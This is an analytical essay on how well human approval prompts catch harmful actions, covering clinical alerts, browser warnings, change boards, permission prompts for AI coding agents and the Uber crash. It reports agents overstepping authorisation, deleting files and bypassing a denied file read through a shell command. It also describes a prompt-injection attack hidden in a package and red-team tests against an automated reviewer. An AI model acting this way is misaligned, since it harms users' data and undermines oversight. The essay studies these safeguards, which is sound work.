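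Even an independent second reading is worth less than the first, because there is less harm left to catch. In the earlier example of a 10,000-dollar loss, a reading that caught 80% of harmful requests was worth 8 dollars. A second, independent reading catches 80% of those the first missed and is worth 1.60 dollars. If both people struggle with the same obscure requests, as in the table, the second reading is worth 70 cents, which pays for 42 seconds of an approver's time at a dollar a minute. A second signature is therefore hard to justify on every request, but easily worth requiring on the few that could cost millions.

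A company can test its second approver by planting harmful requests that cannot actually run, asking the first approver to allow them, and seeing whether the second refuses. Over enough tests, the share the second approver refuses shows how often they would catch harmful requests that the first had missed. If they refuse a much smaller share than when they believe they are the only approver, they are relying on their colleague's signature.

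## Field records from hospitals, browsers and software changes

Many organisations keep years of logs that show how people answered real approval requests, though few plant harmful requests to test their approvers. Hospitals record what doctors do with drug warnings, browser makers record what users do with security warnings, and banks record which software changes their committees approve. The people in these records were doing their ordinary work, and their decisions affected real patients and customers. As with other approval logs, though, usually nobody knows which answers were right.

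### Alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for instance if the drug interacts badly with another the patient takes. A doctor who overrides the alert approves the flagged order, so the override rate is the approval rate for flagged orders.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The main exception was serious overdose alerts, of which doctors at one teaching hospital overrode only 27%. At a hospital in Boston, the override rate for definite allergy alerts rose from 49% to 73% over five years.

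Override rates have stayed high since. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found nearly the same range, from 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

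Many of the alerts were wrong, so these figures do not by themselves show that the safeguard failed. In two early studies that checked, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false. A false alert can come from an out-of-date list of medicines or a mistaken allergy record. Even a correct alert may not justify changing the order if the patient has taken both drugs before without trouble or has no good alternative. Van der Sijs therefore treats only unjustified overrides as a problem.

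### How reviewers judge an override

To find out how many overrides were justified, researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patients' charts. The reviewers first agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published studies. They count an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason meets the criteria and the chart supports it. The reasons doctors give most often are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before.

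Reviewers in the same study usually agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. But results vary widely between studies, with reviewers judging anywhere from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. In two studies of intensive care units, both begun in 2016, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate. Doctors in the two places are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap probably comes mostly from which alerts each study included and how strict its criteria were. A high kappa shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient.

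The results for overrides of allergy alerts are more consistent. In every study for which Poly and colleagues list a separate allergy figure, at least 83% of these overrides were judged appropriate.

Reviews of override studies also need checking, because two of them give different figures for the same 2003 study by Weingart and colleagues. Poly and colleagues list 63.5% of its overrides as appropriate, while Van der Sijs reports that its reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the overrides of valid alerts. The 63.5% seems to be the share of alerts that were valid, since 36.5% were false. If so, about 97% of the overrides were justified, since overriding a false alert is also justified.

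Oppenheim and colleagues' 2002 study of doses for patients with kidney disease allows a rough estimate of how well doctors told correct alerts from false ones. The doctors overrode 68% of all alerts but only 48% of the correct ones. If 39% of the alerts were false, as appears to be the case, they must have overridden nearly all of the false ones. They could not have produced such a large difference by clicking without reading.

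Reviewers often have little information about why a prescriber overrode an alert. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), AHRQ PSNet's summary of an earlier study, reports that 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification for their overrides. A prescriber may have had a good reason and not typed it, or typed a standard reason without thinking.

### Workload, complexity and repetition

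*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians stop accepting alerts. The first is cognitive overload, where clinicians have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. The second is desensitisation, where they get used to an alert.

Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and less than 0.05% of the drug alerts.

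To test overload, the researchers measured how many patients and visits each clinician had in a year, how ill the patients were, how many alerts appeared per visit, and what share of alerts were repeats. They counted an alert as a repeat if it had already been shown to the same clinician about the same patient that year. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

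The amount of work made no detectable difference. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower rate. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit. If the extra reminder causes the drop, adding it could slightly reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians act on. Three reminders per visit at 20% would produce 0.6 acceptances, while four at 14% would produce 0.56.

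Clinicians with sicker patients accepted fewer reminders, but the link fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the other factors. Clinicians also tended to accept fewer drug alerts when the alerts were repeated, but acceptance was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but still accepted only 0.9%.

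To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. They attribute the decline to the season, since many patients have had the vaccine elsewhere by late winter.

This is the best field evidence that repetition matters more than workload, but it has weaknesses. A yearly count of visits doesn't show how rushed a clinician was on a particular afternoon. The test of desensitisation used only six reminders, and clinicians who already saw thousands of alerts a year may have stopped paying attention to alerts in that format before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

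Low acceptance could also cause repeated reminders. If a clinician declines a reminder about an overdue test, the test is still overdue at the next visit and the reminder is likely to return. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on whether they accept.

The data on repeated alerts are more useful for designing approval gates. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Asking again almost never changed the decision, though the log doesn't record whether the clinicians were right to keep overriding the alert.

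### Browser warnings

The results for browser warnings are more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users in the spring and early summer of 2013. Some warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software (malware) or tried to steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that users bypassed.

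| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two rows come close to measuring a catch rate. Both browsers used the same list of dangerous sites, which was almost never wrong, so nearly everyone who bypassed a warning was taking a real risk. Users were ordinary people who had no training and wanted to see the page, but they still heeded between 77% and 93% of these malware and phishing warnings.

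SSL warnings were far less reliable, because a badly configured website triggers the same warning as an attack. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using SSL triggered a false warning. The browser data didn't identify which warnings were false, so it can't show how many Chrome users were right to click through them.

The difference between 33% and 70% also doesn't measure the effect of design alone. Bypassing the warning took three clicks in Firefox and only one in Chrome, but the extra clicks probably deterred few people, since Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and users still bypassed more of them. Firefox's SSL warning also showed a policeman and called the connection "untrusted", which may have put people off. On certain important sites, such as PayPal, Chrome did not let users bypass the warning. Its figures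 exclude those cases, and this omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The two browsers may also attract different people, and the Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings, shown to users of test versions.

Another likely cause is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. For the same behavior, Firefox records one bypass out of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome records nine out of ten, or 90%. A company that stops its approval gate from repeating questions may likewise see the approval rate fall without anyone becoming more careful.

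Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue. They bypassed the most common SSL error more often and faster than the rarer ones. About half of the bypasses for that error took under 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. But the differences between errors suggest that some users were reading the warnings, and about a fifth of users declined when Firefox offered to remember their decision to trust a site.

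These rates come from the 2013 versions of the browsers. Both browsers have since had their SSL warnings redesigned, and Chrome now remembers for a limited time that a user chose to proceed.

### Permissions on Android phones

A warning can also fail because people don't know it is there. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. The list might say that the app could read text messages or use the camera. Users had to accept every permission or not install the app.

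Researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 choose and install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Of the laboratory group, 42% did not know that permissions existed, though a fifth could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of them. These figures come from self-reports and a small observed group, so they are less reliable than the browser data.

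Fewer users understood the warnings than paid attention to them. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Android's design was partly responsible. The researchers wrote a question about the camera permission and discovered only later that any app could already view and edit the user's photos without permission. Since even the researchers had misunderstood the system, users who relied on the warning were unlikely to understand it.

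Android dropped this design in 2015. Apps now ask for sensitive permissions, such as camera or location access, while running, and users can refuse one and keep the app. The new prompts interrupt people more often but appear when the reason for the request is clearer, which makes them more like an agent's approval gate. The 2012 figures predate these prompts, so they don't measure how well people answer them.

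### Change advisory boards

In many companies, engineers can't put an important change into a live service until a change advisory board approves it. The board is often made up of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change, and it may meet once a week. It exists partly to satisfy rules against people approving their own work.

A weekly meeting can't examine many changes closely. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* says that large organisations often make dozens or even hundreds of changes a day. At 100 each working day, a two-hour weekly meeting would have about 14 seconds for each change.

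*Implementing technology change*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' change-approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

The FCA reasonably says that the approval figures raise questions about the boards' effectiveness, but the incident rates don't show that the boards failed. Major changes are more complex, and perhaps more of them would have gone wrong without a board. Engineers may also withdraw or repair weak proposals before the meeting, which would leave the board little to reject. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused an incident, even though firms often shorten their checks for them. This comparison is also doubtful, because an emergency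 change usually follows an incident that is already open, and staff may not record its side effects as a new one.

DORA, a research programme that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim ran before Google acquired it, compares many companies by surveying their staff. Their book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports that companies with external approval released software more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. External approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. The book concludes that such approval is worse than having no approval process.

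DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that slow approval leads teams to release their work in larger batches, which are riskier. It instead recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests. The FCA's records fit part of this account, since firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems.

The finding about delay is easy to believe, because waiting for a committee takes time. The finding about failures is weaker, because companies don't adopt boards at random. Suppose boards cut the share of changes that fail from 20% to 15% at companies with fragile systems, while 15% fail at companies with sturdier systems and no board. If only the fragile companies have boards, a survey will find no correlation between boards and failure rates, even though the boards prevent a quarter of the failures at those companies. If cautious companies adopt boards,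 the survey could instead make boards look more effective than they are. Respondents may also not know their company's exact failure rate, or may count failures differently.

A separate survey, described in Forrester's *The New Change Management*, also found no link between sending every change to a board and fewer failed changes. It found that effective change management was associated with more reliable services. Together, the surveys give good reason to doubt that a distant committee catches many errors, but they don't show that approval is worse than having none.

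### What the logs leave out

Most of the overrides in a log can be justified even when doctors acted on few of the alerts that deserved action. Suppose doctors override 920 of 1,000 alerts and reviewers judge 80% of those overrides justified. The doctors then wrongly dismissed the other 184. If all 80 of the alerts they followed deserved action, they acted on 80 of 264 such alerts, a catch rate of 30%. If some of the 80 did not, the rate is lower.

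Counting injuries doesn't show which overrides were wrong, because a wrong override usually harms nobody and a justified one sometimes precedes harm. For example, a patient who needs a drug may suffer its known side effects even though the doctor weighed them properly. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, patients suffered adverse events after between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also assessed whether better decisions could have prevented the events. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

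In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked doctors and pharmacists about 24 alerts that doctors nearly always override. They found that switching these alerts off across a whole hospital was problematic, partly because doctors differ in what they know about drugs. An alert that is useless to one doctor may stop another from making a mistake, and a combined override rate does not show this.

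Identical override records can also have different causes. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, some staff said that alerts didn't cause them fatigue because the alerts were so poor that they didn't rely on them. A doctor who doesn't rely on poor alerts and an exhausted colleague who no longer takes in good ones would leave the same long series of overrides.

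## Records and trials of permission prompts for AI agents

Hospital and bank logs rarely show which approvals were wrong. Researchers who study AI agents can find this out more easily by showing someone a harmful request without letting it run. Anthropic did this in 2026 with more than a thousand people. Other researchers have run smaller trials, questioned programmers and collected reports of lost files.

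### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic wanted to know whether an automated reviewer could replace the permission prompts in Claude Code. Its reviewer, auto mode, uses a separate model to check actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its usual text. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

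Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With so many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points.

People also caught less as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Tiredness and repetition could each explain the fall, and the study can't separate them because both build up during a session. Which testers reached 50 prompts may also explain some of the fall. A tester who reads every command gets through fewer in an hour, so those who reached 50 may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

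A catch rate of 5% is close to no checking. People refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one late in a session. Anthropic did not report their refusal rate for harmless prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### What people caught that the reviewer missed

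The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved. People refused 143 commands, including six that the reviewer allowed, and the reviewer also blocked the other 137. The remaining 110 commands got past both the person and the reviewer.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

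People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so people and the reviewer probably found some of the same commands hard to judge. If each command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

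People might add more than this on their own projects. In tests that Anthropic described in March 2026, when the reviewer let a dangerous command through, it had usually recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite history that colleagues share. Users know what they meant, so they don't have to infer it as the reviewer does. People in a vendor's test environment have less of this knowledge, so the trial gave them little chance to use their main advantage.

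### Reasons for caution

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The setting may also have made people look worse than they are, because their own files were not at risk and some testers may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. It is unclear how much the testers knew about commands, since the article calls them professional testers but the caption of its chart calls them developers.

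The 89% could be less reliable because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only 20, most of the reviewer's 116 misses might come from two or three of them, and a different 20 could have produced a quite different figure.

The largest gap is that Anthropic gives no figure from the August trial for false blocks, meaning harmless commands that the reviewer stops. In the March tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When Anthropic used only the reviewer's quick first stage, misses fell to 6.6% but false blocks rose to 8.5%. The August trial may have used a different version of the reviewer, so its false-block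 rate remains unknown.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 89% of those, a false-block rate of 0.4% means it will block about nine harmful actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try another approach after a false block. However, false blocks make it harder to interpret how often the reviewer intervenes. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer "is doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the agent never attempts anything harmful.

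The software developer Simon Willison, who wrote about the announcement the next day, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. He points out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads. In his example, a third-party package tells the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks like routine preparation, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

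Anthropic commissioned outside tests of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with auto mode on. The test could hardly show what the reviewer added, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average. Apollo Research, another outside firm, designed attacks to get past the reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

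### How people answer prompts at work

People approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. One reason may be that plans are easier to judge, since they describe what the agent intends to do to the whole project. But people may also reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design, and plans may need correcting far more often than commands do. The gap shows that users don't approve everything they are shown, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

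Many users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all active users with such broad rules is somewhere between about a quarter and a half.

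A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If harmful commands are spread evenly across sessions, permission prompts that catch 13.6% of them in the other three-quarters of sessions catch about 10% overall. Broad rules that approve commands in advance would lower this further.

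Practitioners describe their own behaviour more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, "so after that, I stopped caring". Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

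About 77% of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access. Focusing on risky requests would be a sensible use of limited attention, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests they were not doing this. The survey respondents may be more careful than the testers, since they volunteered for a study of permissions and were describing work on their own machines. They may also overestimate how careful they are, like the pilots who "remembered" signs that had never appeared.

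### Harm after the prompt

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm scoring 7 or higher appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

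These figures are shares of flagged sessions. Because Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, the figures can't show which mode is safer overall. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer.

The two groups of users had also chosen their modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the reviewer as a research preview on 24 March, and it became generally available only on 10 July. People who used it in May and June had therefore switched it on, and may have been more experienced or working on safer tasks. The grading is another weakness, because the model that graded the sessions may also have been too quick to treat a vague instruction as permission. It would then have labelled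 some of the reviewer's misses as harm that the user had requested.

Public reports of damage show in more detail what goes wrong. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Shawn Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports about agents and files from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and most of the rest came from social media, forums and blogs. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 flaws with no known harm.

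User review was a factor in 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; six involved both. The researchers attributed more reports to the model (168) and to the software around it (218), and most reports had several causes. Of the cases where they could tell whether the files were recovered, 40% ended in partial or total loss. Among users whose awareness was known, 10% noticed the damage only later and 8% remained unaware of it.

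The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reported incidents, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions now start with prompts bypassed. If that share held for all the products and years the reports cover, automatic approval would be hardly more common in the reports than in ordinary use. But nobody knows the true share, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a command they refused in time.

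Some reports show that refusing a request may not prevent the harm. When a user or a rule denied an agent access to a file through its built-in reading tool, the agent could still read the file with a shell command. An interviewee in the survey study said he had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, after which it stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether it was respecting his refusals. A test that counts refusals may overstate how much harm a gate prevents.

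### Rules that people write in advance

A standing rule could avoid some of these problems, because the user makes the decision once, before the prompts begin. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that tried to take 18 actions during a day of emails and travel. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the tasks required.

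One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. A second group of 44 saw only the ten actions that a model passed on to them, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 set four rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who answered every prompt blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Those who saw only the ten actions blocked 53.9%. People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest, about 40%. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20 percentage points below that of the group that answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between the rule writers and the group that saw ten actions was smaller and was not statistically significant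 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the rules (114 of 140) were set to "ask", which left the decision to a prompt. Another 16 were set to "never", and 10 allowed the action automatically. This group faced 245 excessive actions, seven per person. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them, and the automatic rules allowed 15. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

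One reason to choose "ask" was that a rule against spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, while a rule allowing it would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. That can't be the only reason, because 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, where every action went too far and "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted. They had to choose before they knew what the assistant would do.

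"Ask" rules explain why writing rules added little protection. People who wrote rules were less protected than those who had none because they approved a larger share of the prompts they saw. If they had refused prompts as often as the group that answered every one, they would have blocked about 150 of the 245 actions (61%), but they blocked only 97.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by people who answered every prompt | Approved by rule-writers when asked |
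|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The most cautious rule-writers had chosen "never" and so never saw the prompts, which may explain some of the difference but can't explain much of it. For the travel insurance, 31 of the 35 saw a prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54% (19 of 35), still well above 35%. The same calculation leaves a gap for every action except the phone call.

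Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since rule-writers answered about 11 prompts each and the other group answered 18. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already protected them and took a prompt as a sign that the system was working, but Yan's experiment can't test this. It does show that people's sense of control is a poor guide, because all three groups reported similarly high levels of it.

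The trial was small and had no real consequences. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The gap was 25 points among the 94 people in the analysis who joined before then, so the late recruits did not create it, but only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Yan's participants refused about 60% of excessive actions, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of dangerous commands. Nearly everything about Yan's task made refusing easier, so the difference is not evidence that people without software experience make better approvers.

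More than a third of the actions in Yan's study went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of prompts. Yan's participants also had no other task. They each answered prompts for 18 actions, taking about eight seconds per action on average. Anthropic's testers were writing code, and each prompt interrupted them.

The prompts were clearer. "Read your private messages" states the effect of an action in everyday words, whereas an approver has to work out what a shell command will do. Yan's participants had also answered eight questions beforehand, including whether an assistant should buy an optional extra they had not asked for. They may have learned from these questions what to look for. Anthropic kept its testers unaware of what it was measuring, which put them closer to the position of someone at work.

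"Harmful" also meant different things. Phoning the airport was unnecessary but hardly dangerous, and 88% of people allowed it. The group that answered every prompt blocked 68% of the other harmful actions. But a public post about being away from home is much less alarming than a destructive command, so the difference in severity should have favoured Anthropic's testers.

The two trials differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters. In the earlier permission-prompt trial, half the requests were unsafe and people caught 45% of those, which suggests that people can miss most unsafe requests even when they are frequent. Anthropic's figure is the better guide for a programmer halfway through a long session. Yan's may be a better guide for someone who answers a few plainly worded questions a day, though that person would see far fewer excessive actions.

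### Checking at fewer points

If people can't keep checking every action, they could check less often. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) address the opposite problem in *When Should Users Check?*, that many agents ask for confirmation only when the whole task is finished. They watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as travel planning, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the error, corrected it and made the agent redo everything after it.

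This pattern makes it possible to calculate when a check saves time. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of 20 seconds each and goes wrong at step 6. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 25 steps, which takes 500 seconds. If she also checks after steps 10 and 20, it must redo only five, which takes 100 seconds. The two extra checks save 400 seconds of rework. If each check takes 30 seconds, the two save time on average when the chance of such an error is above 60/400, or 15%. Checking after every step would add 29 checks, which would take 14.5 minutes, longer than the 10-minute task.

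Zhou and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation in a model for deciding when to ask for confirmation. They then had 48 people supervise agents both ways and repair the agents' mistakes. Confirmation at intermediate points cut the average time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The experiment did not compare these checks with approval of every action. Time is also the wrong measure for irreversible harm, because a check after step 10 cannot prevent an agent from deleting a database at step 6.

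Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic analysed sessions of people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people allow it more autonomy as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions.

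McCain and colleagues attribute both changes to a shift in strategy. New users are more likely to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report on AI safety research had more than 100 contributors, also see the finding as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. The Decoder gives the finding less weight and says experienced users do not intervene much more often.

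The interruption rate can't settle this, because turns vary in how many actions they contain. If a new user's turns average ten actions and she interrupts 5% of turns, she steps in once every 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns average 25 actions and he interrupts 9% of turns, he steps in once every 278 actions, so he intervenes less often per action. People also interrupt for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their minds about a design. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time.

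## Accident reports and laws on who answers for an approved action

Three well-documented cases make it possible to examine who answered for the result when nobody stopped a machine in time, and how much the person in the loop could see and do. A test driver for Uber failed to stop a self-driving car, American missile crews shot down friendly aircraft, and doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected claims without opening the patients' files. Only the doctors clearly worked at an approval gate. The driver could override the car, but it didn't need her approval to keep going, and the missile crews operated a system whose procedures were largely automatic.

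### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

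According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Vasquez saw none of this because the tablet beside her showed only the route and the car's progress along it.

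The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false detection could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave no warning during the delay, and its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Vasquez also had a clear view through the windscreen. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about two seconds to stop. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment, but she was looking down until about one second before impact.

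She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. But her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing had happened. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's objection to charges of complacency does little to defend her if she was watching television.

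Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, then switched to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely looked at the footage. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine.

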